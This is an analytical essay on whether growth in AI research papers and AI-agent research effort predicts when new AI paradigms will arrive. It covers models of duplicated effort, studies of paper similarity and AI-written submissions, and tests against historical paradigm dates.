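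Reasoning models were probably the most important change in AI since ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of these models. A forecaster reading the literature in late 2024 would have found papers on the techniques behind them, but none explaining how to put those techniques together. That gap lasted about four months, until the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account in January 2025 of how it had trained a comparable model.

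Google DeepMind has become more secretive too. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the laboratory had toughened its review of papers before publication and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Anthropic doesn't usually share details either. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR see internal evidence but redacted most of what METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Developers normally keep even the amount of computing power used for a model secret. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that disclosing the company's figures would put it at some disadvantage against its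 competitors.

If companies delay every paper by six months, or always withhold the same share of their work, the paper count is too low but still grows at the right rate. If the share they withhold rises, the count grows too slowly. As a made-up example, if companies withheld a tenth of their research in 2016 and half of it in 2026, while the research itself grew fivefold, their published papers would have grown only 2.8-fold. Company papers are a small part of the literature, so even this would hardly change the total. The bigger problem is that companies have the most reason to hide the results that work best.

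### Proposals on the shelf

Scott Alexander thinks the timing of the next paradigm depends mostly on when large laboratories start looking for one. In an Astral Codex Ten essay on new paradigms, he argues that past paradigms became useful when the old one could no longer turn extra scale into better results. Language models still improve as they grow, so he expects the laboratories not to risk money on alternatives. If the improvement stops, he predicts a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have "lying around", after which scaling will continue where it left off.

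If researchers turn to alternatives only when language models stall, new papers just add to the proposals available to try, and adding more soon stops helping. Suppose each proposal has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. With ten proposals, the chance that at least one works is about 10%. With 100 it is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. After that, another thousand papers could hardly change the outcome, and the date of a new paradigm would depend on when language models stalled. Real proposals aren't independent, though. Many share an assumption and will all fail if it is false, so having many proposals may help much less than their number suggests.

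The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* mentions a growing number of researchers who see language models as a dead end and want new designs. It is less clear whether laboratories have to be stuck before they listen to these researchers. OpenAI released o1 about five months before GPT-4.5, a bigger model of the conventional kind, so it was pursuing both approaches at once. Radar Digital reports that GPT-4.5 did better than o3, a later reasoning model, at predicting text, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index against o3's 149. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training, so developing one was a small risk, and it doesn't show that OpenAI would have risked as much on a true rival to language models.

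AlexNet is a more awkward case for Alexander. Three people at a university built it with two graphics cards, and the result was so good that big companies soon adopted the approach. Nobody had to run out of ways to improve the old methods first. A new paradigm could arrive the same way if it works at small scale. If it looks mediocre until somebody spends a fortune on it, like the algorithms Davidson describes, the laboratories' willingness to bet on it matters much more.

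Alexander also expects the next paradigm to spread faster than the last. It took five years to get from the Transformer to ChatGPT, but he says most of that time went into scaling up, and the laboratories already have the computing power. That is plausible for a design that runs well on the chips they own. Hooker's argument suggests that a very different design might run poorly on those chips, which would bring back the delay.

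### Research effort from AI agents

The 2026 reports on AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) raise a problem for counting researchers as well as for counting papers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) compares how long agents and people in its research organisation work. Agents worked fewer total hours than people before June 2026, but by mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

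If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, research effort would have quadrupled with no added researchers. Suppose the whole field made the same jump overnight, after its effort had been doubling every 2.7 years. The total research done so far, which is what matters in the logarithmic model, would then double in about ten months instead of 2.7 years, and again in about 15 more months. Later doublings would gradually return to the old pace unless the number of agents kept growing faster than before. In the proportional model, the rate of discovery would quadruple at once and stay four times as high as it would otherwise have been.

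An agent's workday probably contributes much less than that to finding paradigms. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a tiny part of what the agents write. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also says that computing power limits progress and may limit it more as agents remove other obstacles.

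According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), agents in October completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in August. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. A count of OpenAI's researchers would show none of this, but counting tasks would probably overstate the change, because agents do best on routine tasks.

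In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to the news site Decrypt. The findings accompanied Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

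Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be supplying the extra effort that the laboratory needs just to keep its progress steady. The logarithmic model would then predict DeepMind's steady trend, and a forecaster who expected faster discoveries because of the rise in AI-written code would be wrong.

METR's result for Anthropic suggests a real acceleration. Scripps News (2026), in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reports that the company is developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a plausible range of 1.3 to three times and says METR thinks AI's own work probably caused most of the increase.

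The blogger nostalgebraist disputes that explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when agents were too weak to be the cause, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got its gains from large-scale reasoning training later. If this is right, a single discovery could have caused both accelerations. It would also mean that publishing the idea didn't make it equally useful to everyone straight away, since DeepSeek's paper had been out for most of a year before Anthropic sped up.

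None of these measurements covers inventing a new approach. The closest test is in Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper they had never seen. The paper's technique lets an AI system learn from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. This is one technique, and a modest one compared with a paradigm, but the result suggests that a forecast of new paradigms shouldn't yet count an agent's workday as equal to a human's.

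A better count would have to come from the laboratories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. A forecaster could learn more about effort inside these companies from the first and third measures than from their publications.

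### Where the ideas came from

Defenders of paper counts can reply that nearly every important idea in modern AI appeared in an open paper. Google published the Transformer in 2017. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human preferences the same year, and Google researchers showed in 2022 that language models solve more problems when prompted to reason in steps. Even the companies that hide their methods built them from these ideas. So the number of papers might still track the supply of ideas, even if computing power and money decide when people use them.

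This reply is strongest if the delay between publishing an idea and adopting it is roughly constant. A growing supply of ideas would then lead to a growing number of new approaches later. But the delays have varied a lot. Convolutional networks took 23 years to get from LeCun's work on reading postal codes to AlexNet, while the Transformer took five years to get to ChatGPT. A forecaster who knew how many good ideas researchers had published by 1995 would still have needed to know about graphics cards to predict AlexNet's success in 2012.

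The supply of ideas also matters only while it limits progress. Kaplan claims that algorithms have driven most recent progress, which suggests that good ideas are still scarce and so favours counting them. The claim is weaker evidence for counting papers, since Anthropic's researchers are producing many of those ideas and needn't publish them.

Companies may also stop publishing their important ideas. One DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that they couldn't imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper for general use today. If a company keeps such an important idea to itself, outsiders can't build on it, and it won't be published until somebody else works it out. DeepSeek did this for reasoning models in four months, but it knew from o1 that the approach worked.

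## How many separate attempts a year's papers contain

DeepSeek's paper on how to train a reasoning model described much of what OpenAI had already worked out in secret, so the field gained one idea from the work of two laboratories. If many papers repeat each other like this, a field can publish far more papers without trying many more ideas.

### A small model of overlap

Suppose a field could try 1,000 different approaches, and each paper picks one at random without regard to the others. A paper has a 999 in 1,000 chance of missing any particular approach, so for N papers

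approaches tried = 1,000 × (1 − 0.999^N)

A thousand papers cover about 632 approaches, because many papers cover the same ones. Tripling the papers to three thousand raises the number of approaches to about 950, an increase of only about 50%. In the economists' equations, this much duplication, known as "stepping on toes", would mean a λ of about 0.37.

The result depends on how many possible approaches there are. If there were a million, 1,000 papers would cover almost 1,000 of them and 3,000 papers almost 3,000, as in the proportional model. Nobody knows the real number, partly because it depends on how different two projects must be to count as different approaches.

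Researchers also don't pick approaches at random. If 80% of papers go to the same 50 popular approaches and the rest spread evenly over the other 950, then 1,000 papers cover only about 230 approaches, and 3,000 cover about 495. Both figures are much lower than under random choice, but tripling the papers more than doubles coverage, because the field is further from running out of untried approaches. Bunching therefore hurts discovery, but growth in papers can still help.

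Paper counts become a poor measure when papers bunch more around popular approaches as a field grows. If the share of papers outside the 50 popular approaches falls from 20% to 10% while the number of papers triples to 3,000, the number of approaches covered rises by only a third, to about 307. The change in bunching therefore matters more to a forecaster than the amount of it. Citations have become more concentrated and authors have been moving into AI, but neither trend shows directly whether papers repeat each other.

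### Are papers becoming more alike?

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, tried to measure this from the full text of papers. Repetition rises automatically as a literature grows, because each new paper has more old ones to resemble, so they compared every paper with a sample of fixed size. In the small model, the chance that two given papers share an approach doesn't depend on how many other papers exist. It is one in 1,000 if researchers spread evenly across approaches and about one in 78 if they bunch. Comparing papers with a fixed-size sample comes close to measuring that chance.

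They searched CORE, a large database of open-access research, for eight subjects, including machine learning, medicine and astrophysics. For each subject and each year from 2015 to 2025, they took 300 papers, about 26,000 in all, and compared them with 3,000 from the previous five years. They cut each paper into overlapping passages of 160 words and used a language model to convert every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar lists. Two passages matched if their lists were very close and they shared at least six distinctive words. They excluded pairs with five consecutive words or an author in common, so that the method would find resemblance rather than copying.

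Between 2015 and 2020, an average of 0.43% of a paper's text matched something in the sample. By 2025 the average was 1.34%, 3.1 times as much. The rise came mainly from more papers having a match rather than from a few papers having many. In 2025, a quarter of papers had one. The later paper in a match seldom cited the earlier one. In a separate check on machine learning alone, the matched share rose 2.8-fold even after Doron-Arad and Mossel removed the field's stock phrases.

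They then checked whether the matched passages expressed the same idea. One AI model condensed each passage into a statement of at most 20 words, and another judged whether each pair of statements made essentially the same claim. They found 139 such pairs in 2025, 5.4 times the average of 26 a year from 2015 to 2020. Taken at face value, that would be like cutting the number of equally popular approaches in the small model from 1,000 to 186.

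The comparison of shared ideas in 2016 and 2025 may be misleading. The search began with passages that were already similar in wording. If authors in 2025 phrase things more alike, perhaps because they use the same chatbots, the method will detect repeated ideas that it would have missed in 2016. The numbers are also small, with 139 pairs found in about 7.2 million comparisons between papers, or one in every 52,000. Two papers can also share a background fact while making quite different contributions.

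Doron-Arad and Mossel caution that papers with similar text can still be novel, since someone could write up a new finding largely in familiar passages. They consider language models a plausible contributor to the rise in similarity but don't claim to have shown it. The best-fitting start of the trend is 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots probably aren't the whole explanation. The study is decent evidence that papers have become more alike, but weaker evidence that researchers are trying fewer things.

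### What scientists who use AI choose to study

AI tools might reduce bunching by freeing researchers to try odd ideas, or increase it by drawing them all to the problems the tools handle well. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of either effect in 41.3 million papers from biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where people develop AI methods, so the results are only suggestive for AI research itself.

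Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't. But when Hao and colleagues placed papers on a numerical map of topics, samples of AI papers spanned a range 4.63% smaller than samples of other papers, and were more tightly clustered within it. The narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. A topic's popularity and funding explained almost none of it. The best explanation was that scientists applied AI to subjects that already had plenty of data.

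Most of this evidence predates chatbots, and it can't fully separate what AI does to scientists from which scientists adopt it, though the gap in output held up when the team compared people with similar early careers. The gap in output is also much larger than the gap in ground covered. If a group writes three times as many papers and each sample of them covers 5% less ground, the group has probably still explored more than before, but much less than three times as much.

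### Finding the same thing at the same time

Researchers sometimes repeat each other's work without copying it. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 three. He thought that many discoveries that seem to have one discoverer would have had several if the others hadn't heard the news and stopped.

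The historian Derek de Solla Price compared these cases in 1963 with a model like the one above. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, two men grab the same apple in 184 cases and three do in 61, close to Merton's 179 and 51. The match in totals depends on the choice of 1,000 apples, but the ratio of doubles to triples depends only on the number of men per apple, and Merton's ratio fits a little under one. With one man per apple, 368 apples are left on the tree. With three, only 50 would be left, and two or more men would grab the same apple for 80% of the 1,000 apples.

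Two machine learning groups posted essentially the same way to train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data, such as images, into short codes and then to produce new images from random codes. Training one was difficult because the network includes a random step, and the usual training method can't be used to adjust what comes before it. Both groups drew the randomness separately and fed it in from outside, which leaves an ordinary calculation that the usual method can handle. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, in Amsterdam, posted the idea in December 2013, and Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra, at DeepMind, posted it about four weeks later.

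If either team had never existed, the field would have lost about a month, and a third team would have helped very little. So when many people are already close to an idea, publishing more papers may bring its discovery forward by only weeks. But this can't be true of all ideas. Nobody notices the ideas that several teams could have found but none did, and the new paradigm a forecaster is waiting for may well be one of them.

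### Failures that nobody publishes

Publication should prevent some of this overlap, since people can read what others have tried and try something else. With perfect knowledge of past work, 1,000 papers written one after another would cover all 1,000 approaches instead of 632.

Machine learning is a long way from that, because its researchers mostly publish successes. Karl and colleagues distinguish two kinds of negative result: a new method fails to beat existing ones, or an established method turns out to work less well than people thought. They believe the second kind is easier to publish. The first is more useful to anyone searching for a new approach, because it shows what others have already tried. Karl and colleagues compare the field to a program that learns by trial and error but receives only rewards, never penalties.

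A paper count leaves out failed attempts that go unpublished. If there are two of these for every published paper, 1,000 papers represent 3,000 attempts, and the field in the small model has tried 950 approaches rather than 632. A forecaster who sees only the papers would overestimate the number of untried approaches by 318.

Other sciences reduce repeated failures by registering experiments before running them. Karl and colleagues think this hasn't caught on in machine learning partly because the field moves so fast and researchers want to change plans midway. Conferences have begun trying other remedies. According to *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026), NeurIPS now lets authors label their type of contribution, with negative results as one option, and asks reviewers to judge novelty by that type's standards. If this works, paper counts will rise, and the extra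 papers will keep other researchers from repeating failed experiments.

### The 60,000 submissions to ICLR 2027

The small model's jump from 1,000 papers to 3,000 now has a real counterpart. Hiemstra (2026), a computer scientist, reported on the social network Mastodon that ICLR 2027 had received 60,000 submissions, about three times the previous year's 19,525. He attached a screenshot of a post by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, who says this is more than all the conference's previous years combined.

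ICLR's blog hadn't published a total by late November, so the figure comes from those posts. It fits the earlier record. Zhou's table gives 55,972 for 2026, which can't be that year's submissions and is almost certainly the running total since 2013. Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics* lists only 67 submissions for 2013 and 1,013 for 2018, so most of that total comes from recent years. Accepted papers at the leading conferences have been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that rate tripling would take more than four years.

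It's hard to believe that the number of separate attempts tripled in one year. Some submissions were probably papers that NeurIPS had rejected in September, around the time of ICLR's deadline. Others came from people new to the field. ICLR's program chairs wrote before the deadline that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference. Those that went through full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the reviewing committee. The chairs expected many more such papers for 2027, and the total tripled even though they capped submissions at one per new author and 20 for anybody.

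They also partly blame AI, but they point out that much of the field's growth came before AI tools could play a serious part in research. Now someone who can't check a paper's claims can produce a document that looks like a paper.

No public scan shows how many of the 60,000 submissions AI wrote, but there are scans of earlier conferences. TechStory reports that Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, judged 199 of the ICLR 2026 submissions (about 1%) to be entirely AI-generated and another 9% to be more than half AI-generated. Pangram says its software has never flagged an ICLR or NeurIPS paper from before 2022, although it trained the software on some of those papers.

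By the following spring, the share had risen sharply. The organisers of a NeurIPS track for position papers ran the software on 996 submissions to the conference's datasets track from each of 2025 and 2026. It flagged at least half the text in 5.6% of the 2025 papers and 43.7% of the 2026 papers (NeurIPS, 2026). The share of papers flagged from start to finish rose from 0.4% to 2.1%. In a small test, the software ignored proofreading and light editing but caught passages that AI had written from a one-sentence plan. So AI seems to be writing large parts of many papers, but few entire papers. unslop (2026), which makes a rival detector, flagged about a third of recent preprints across ten fields, at a setting that flags 0.4% of papers from before ChatGPT.

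If the NeurIPS figure of 43.7% held for ICLR's 60,000 submissions, roughly 34,000 of them would be mostly human-written, compared with about 17,500 the year before. Even without the flagged papers, submissions would have almost doubled. The true AI share could easily be higher, since AI tools improved between spring and autumn, and a person who writes every word may still have used AI to run the experiments.

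Knowing who wrote the words doesn't settle whether the research is new, because a chatbot can write up a careful experiment that is a separate attempt, and a well-written paper can repeat last year's. Some submissions contain no finished attempt. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, found 20 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 with blanks, or with notes admitting that some of the numbers were placeholders. One states that all its numerical results are hypothetical. Shah says this doesn't establish that AI was involved. Twenty papers are a tiny fraction of 60,000, but his search could find only papers that still contained the evidence.

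As a chief editor of the journal TMLR, he had already invited authors to talk to him about ten papers that he was about to reject without review. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, seven of the papers had an author who turned up, and three had authors who couldn't answer basic questions about their own work. Because all ten were heading for rejection, the proportion is weak evidence about the field as a whole. But a paper whose author doesn't know what problem it addresses is unlikely to start a paradigm, and it adds as much to a paper count as any other.

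AI could still increase the number of real attempts by letting researchers quickly test ideas that nobody would spend a month on. Whether it does depends on which ideas people test. ICLR's chairs think that current systems have poor taste in research questions, even when the answers are correct. If thousands of researchers ask the same few AI systems what to try, they may get similar suggestions, which would push the field towards the bunched version of the small model.

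### When trying again is useful

The small model wrongly favours the sceptics by treating an approach as explored once a single paper has tried it, so that every later paper on the same approach is wasted. Real tests are much less reliable, and a good idea can easily fail its first test, while a bad one can pass. Karl and colleagues note that measured performance can depend on the choice of dataset, how carefully the researchers adjusted the settings, and the random numbers used to start training. They cite a review of machine learning contests which found that in several cases the winner's improvement was smaller than the noise in the scoring.

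Another reason good ideas often need several tries is that the first version is missing something. Researchers proposed diffusion models in 2015, five years before the paper that made them work well. A forecaster who ruled them out in 2015 would have been wrong. Parallel discoveries can also help. GoogLeNet and VGG had different designs, but both had many more layers than earlier networks and both did very well in the 2014 ImageNet contest, so together they were better evidence for depth than either was alone.

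To add this to the model, suppose each attempt at a good approach has only a one-in-five chance of working. The table gives the chance that the field finds one particular good approach. In the bunched rows, that approach is not among the popular 50.

| How papers spread | Tries needed | 1,000 papers | 3,000 papers | Gain from tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | One is enough | 63% | 95% | 1.5 times |
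| 80% on 50 popular approaches | One is enough | 19% | 47% | 2.5 times |
| Evenly | One in five works | 18% | 45% | 2.5 times |
| 80% on 50 popular approaches | One in five works | 4% | 12% | 2.9 times |

The last row is probably the most realistic, and it is the closest to the proportional model. When tests are unreliable and most papers are about something else, the field is so far from exhausting the unpopular approaches that tripling the number of papers nearly triples the chance. Repetition makes k small, but k falls only if a growing share of papers goes to the popular approaches or if the new papers are worse tests than the old ones. Both may well have happened during the tripling at ICLR.

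Repeated attempts also have to differ in ways that matter. Karl and colleagues cite a review of machine learning models for diagnosing COVID-19, which found 2,212 studies, examined the 62 most promising, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. The reviewers blamed faulty methods and biased data, which many of the teams shared, so another thousand papers of the same kind would have added little to the chance of a useful one. Karl and colleagues also say that machine learning would benefit immensely from people rebuilding existing methods and comparing them fairly, but that such repetition is rare because researchers have a much better chance of publishing a new method.

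## How the models fare against the dates of past paradigms

Under the proportional model, new paradigms should have arrived faster and faster as AI papers multiplied. Under the logarithmic model, they should have arrived at a steady rate. If crowding slows discovery, the gaps between them should have grown longer. Researchers can check these predictions against the dates of past paradigms even if nobody knows how many of the papers were separate attempts. But people who write about AI's history disagree about which events count as new paradigms.

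### Four lists of paradigms

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay applying Lindy's law to AI lists six landmark discoveries that led to today's language models, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the reasoning models of 2024. Lu and colleagues, whose data begin in 1990, count three breakthroughs since neural networks came back into favour. Freethink's essay *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* lists four.

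The journalist Karen Hao wrote in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (2019), a study for MIT Technology Review, that each decade since the 1950s essentially had its own dominant technique.

| Period | Astral Codex Ten | Lu and colleagues | Freethink | Hao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | Neural networks (1950s); multi-layer perceptron (1967) | | | Neural networks |
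| 1970s | | | | Symbolic approaches |
| 1980s | | | | Knowledge-based systems |
| 1990s | | | | Bayesian networks |
| 2000s | | | | Support vector machines |
| 2010s | Modern deep learning (2010); Transformer and language models (2017) | AlexNet (2012); Transformer (2017) | Deep networks (2012); Transformer and language models (2017) | Neural networks again |
| 2020s | Human feedback and chatbots (2022); reasoning (2024) | Large language models (about 2022) | Human feedback (2022); reasoning (2024) | |

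Knowledge-based systems follow rules that people write by hand. Bayesian networks and support vector machines learn patterns from data, and both were serious rivals to neural networks for years.

### The price of one paradigm

Three of the lists include the Transformer in 2017, and two of those three start the modern period with AlexNet in 2012. Suppose the field needed all the papers published between 2012 and 2017 to find one paradigm. If the yearly count doubles every two years, the total published in the t years after 2012 is proportional to 2^(t/2) − 1, which is 4.7 in 2017 (t = 5) and 127 in 2026 (t = 14). Under the proportional model, the field should have found 127/4.7, or about 27, paradigms since AlexNet.

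If research grows steadily, the logarithmic model predicts one paradigm every five years, or 2.8 over the same period. Lu and colleagues list two since AlexNet, and the other two modern lists each have three. The table shows the chance of seeing no more than three, assuming discoveries arrive at random.

| Model | Expected paradigms, 2012–2026 | Chance of three or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, papers double every 2 years | 27 | Practically none |
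| Proportional, papers double every 2.7 years | 14 | 0.07% |
| Proportional, papers double every 8.2 years | 4.3 | 38% |
| Proportional, papers double every 11 years | 3.8 | 47% |
| Logarithmic | 2.8 | 69% |

The proportional model does badly on this test if the forecaster counts preprints or papers at the leading conferences. The test can't distinguish the logarithmic model from a proportional model that uses a slowly growing count. When a random process averages three events, the actual number typically differs from three by about 1.7, the square root of three, so anything from one paradigm to five would be unsurprising. If the slow count kept doubling every 11 years, the proportional model would predict 13 paradigms by 2040 and the logarithmic model about six, and only then would the difference be fairly easy to see.

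The probabilities for the two fast-growing counts are too small, though, because the number of papers needed per paradigm is estimated from a single wait. If the Transformer happened to arrive early, a paradigm typically takes more papers than estimated, and the proportional model predicts fewer than 27 paradigms.

A version of the test that doesn't need the number of papers per breakthrough avoids this problem. If papers double every two years, about three-quarters of all papers since AlexNet have appeared since 2022. The proportional model makes each paper equally likely to produce a breakthrough, so the chance that both of Lu and colleagues' later breakthroughs would come from the first quarter of the papers is about 6%. With three breakthroughs, the last in 2024, the chance that all would come from the first half is 12%. If papers double every 11 years, these chances are 38% and 51%.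 The dates therefore cast doubt on the proportional model with a fast-growing count, but don't refute it.

Real paper counts give a similar result. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the five leading conferences accepted 32,049 papers from 2018 to 2022, the years between the Transformer and the boom in language models. They accepted another 46,320 from 2023 to 2025, and three of the five accepted about 19,800 in 2026. If each new paradigm took as many papers as were accepted from 2018 to 2022, the field should have found at least two more by the end of 2026. Alexander and Freethink count one, reasoning models, and Lu and colleagues count none. If the expected number was two, the chance of finding none was 13%.

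### Do the dates show any sign of crowding?

The breakthroughs that Lu and colleagues list are five years apart. If the number of papers doubles every two years, 5.7 times as many were published during the second wait as during the first, so the chance that any one paper starts a paradigm must have fallen a lot. The logarithmic model also predicts this fall. If crowding had delayed discovery, the second wait would have been longer than the first, but both lasted five years.

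Supporters of the theory could reply that it's too early to tell. In Lu and colleagues' data, attention didn't begin to narrow until 2017, so only the wait that ended in about 2022 and the current one could show any effect. Supporters should then expect the next breakthrough after 2027, and an earlier one of the same size would count against the theory.

Another defence is to count only larger changes as paradigms. Human feedback and long reasoning are ways of training and using language models, and nothing has replaced the Transformer on which those models are built. Sakana AI (2026), a Japanese company, describes the current paradigm as scaling up the Transformer with more data and computing power. TheSequence, a newsletter, observes that the release notes for almost any leading model in 2026 still mention a Transformer.

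If only a replacement for the Transformer counts as a new paradigm, the current wait has lasted nine years, compared with seven between Alexander's dates for deep learning and the Transformer. But if paradigms arrived at random, averaging one every seven years, 28% of waits would still last at least nine years. Lu and colleagues also can't easily defend their model by counting only a replacement for the Transformer, since they count large language models as a separate breakthrough.

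Llion Jones, the chief technology officer of Sakana AI, helped invent the Transformer and argues that its success has stifled the freedom that made it possible. He knows the circumstances well, but his company was announcing a research group that would look for alternatives, so it has a reason to think that others are neglecting them.

A modest slowdown could also escape notice. If the rate of discovery fell by 10% with each doubling of the yearly paper count, the average wait would grow from five years to 6.5 over the two and a half doublings between one wait and the next. That increase is too small to detect from two waits.

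Lu and colleagues' own theory doesn't predict how long the wait between paradigms should be. They describe a four-stage cycle: a new paradigm appears, ideas multiply, the stock of ideas levels off or shrinks, and another breakthrough restarts the process. They may be right that the supply of ideas runs down after each breakthrough, but the next paradigm could still arrive on schedule.

### Hindsight

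Alexander chose his landmarks by looking back from today's language models, which leaves out every approach without well-known successors. His list has nothing between 1967 and 2010, while Hao lists four dominant techniques in that period. An AI researcher writing in 1988 would surely have included knowledge-based systems.

The omission changes the result of the test. Four of the five landmarks after the first come from the last 16 years. If the 1950s entry refers to the perceptron of 1957, those are 16 of 69 years, and under the logarithmic model with steady growth the chance of so many landmarks falling in them is about 1%. Under the proportional model with papers doubling every ten years, about two-thirds of all papers come from that period, and the chance is 48%. (Picking the period after seeing the list exaggerates the contrast somewhat.)

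Alexander's long list therefore fits the proportional model better than it fits his own remark that advances usually come at constant intervals. But recent steps towards the current technology are easier to remember and look bigger, so the entries in a list made this way would probably get closer together towards the present whether or not discovery sped up.

If papers double every ten years, the proportional model predicts 32 times as many paradigms in the 2010s as in the 1960s, but Hao's list has one in each. This would be strong evidence against the model if the steadiness were a finding. But her list gives every decade one dominant technique, so it can't show two in the same decade, however fast the field is moving.

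### How big a change has to be

A looser definition of a paradigm can multiply the number of paradigms. Diffusion models are missing from all four lists, although papers about them surged almost as abruptly as papers about language models. Reinforcement learning rose after October 2015, when DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo first beat a professional, and Hao treats this as a shift comparable to the rise of deep learning. If that shift was a new paradigm, it came only three years after AlexNet.

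Khanbayov and Kurban use a much lower threshold. They say that a topic "explodes" if its yearly number of papers at least triples from its 2022 level by 2025, and 30 of the 223 topics they tested met this threshold.

A count of such surges would tend to favour the proportional model automatically. A relative threshold still depends on how fast the whole field grows, although Khanbayov and Kurban say it avoids this. Total papers at the five conferences rose 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, so a topic that only kept its share of papers would have got most of the way to tripling. The faster the field grows, the more topics will cross the threshold, even if none of them has become more important.

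### Invention or success

The wait after AlexNet also depends on whether the next paradigm began when somebody published the idea or when it succeeded. Google published the Transformer in 2017. BERT and the first GPT, two early language models built on it, came out in 2018, and ChatGPT made the approach famous in 2022. The table shows the test's results for each of these dates and for AlphaGo's.

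| Event that ends the first wait | Proportional, papers double every 2 years | Proportional, papers double every 11 years | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 | 69 | 7 | 4.7 |
| Transformer paper, 2017 | 27 | 4 | 2.8 |
| BERT and GPT, 2018 | 18 | 3 | 2.3 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

If we date the paradigm to ChatGPT's release, even the fastest-growing count gives a believable prediction. It falls from 27 to four because the later date adds five years of a rapidly growing literature to the papers counted toward a paradigm. The logarithmic model's prediction changes much less, so a forecaster who is unsure of the dates risks less by using it, though this practical advantage doesn't make the model true.

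Freethink's essay dates the inventions much earlier, arguing that the mechanisms behind all four of its breakthroughs existed by the 1990s. Language models learn by a method that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the kind of reinforcement learning behind chatbots and reasoning models goes back at least to 1992. On this account, each breakthrough came from a new source of data. AlexNet used ImageNet, the Transformer used text from the web, human feedback added people's judgments, and reasoning models learned from programs that can check an answer, such as calculators. The essay suggests video or data from robots as the next source.

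If that is right, most inventions would predate the growth in papers, and the recent dates would show when researchers learned to use new data at scale. In one experiment that supports this theory, researchers spent about a year adjusting an alternative to the Transformer in hundreds of ways, until it performed about as well as the Transformer when both learned from the same data. But the theory does not easily explain the timing. The web held enormous amounts of text well before 2017, and people could always have judged a program's answers. Something else must have determined when the data became useful, and computing power is the obvious candidate.

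### What economists learned from longer lists

Economists have run into the same difficulties with lists of major innovations across the whole economy, which some of them used to test whether innovations cluster about fifty years apart. According to *Long Waves* (Silverberg 2003), the lists mostly came from expert opinion, the dates were often controversial, and it was never clear that every innovation should count equally. An influential early study by Gerhard Mensch used data that later critics considered unrepresentative and more about invention than innovation. Another researcher merged several lists and counted an innovation more than once if it appeared on more than one of them.

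Silverberg and a colleague started from the assumption that innovations arrive at random, as in the AI test. They found that the rate of major innovations had grown by 0.5% to 1% a year, depending on the list, so it doubled every 70 to 140 years. By Derek de Solla Price's figures, the number of scientists doubled about every 15 years. If both estimates are roughly right, the rate of innovation grew only a tenth to a fifth as fast as the number of scientists. This is much closer to the logarithmic model than to the proportional one. The lists contain far more events than the history of AI does, though they were also compiled in hindsight.

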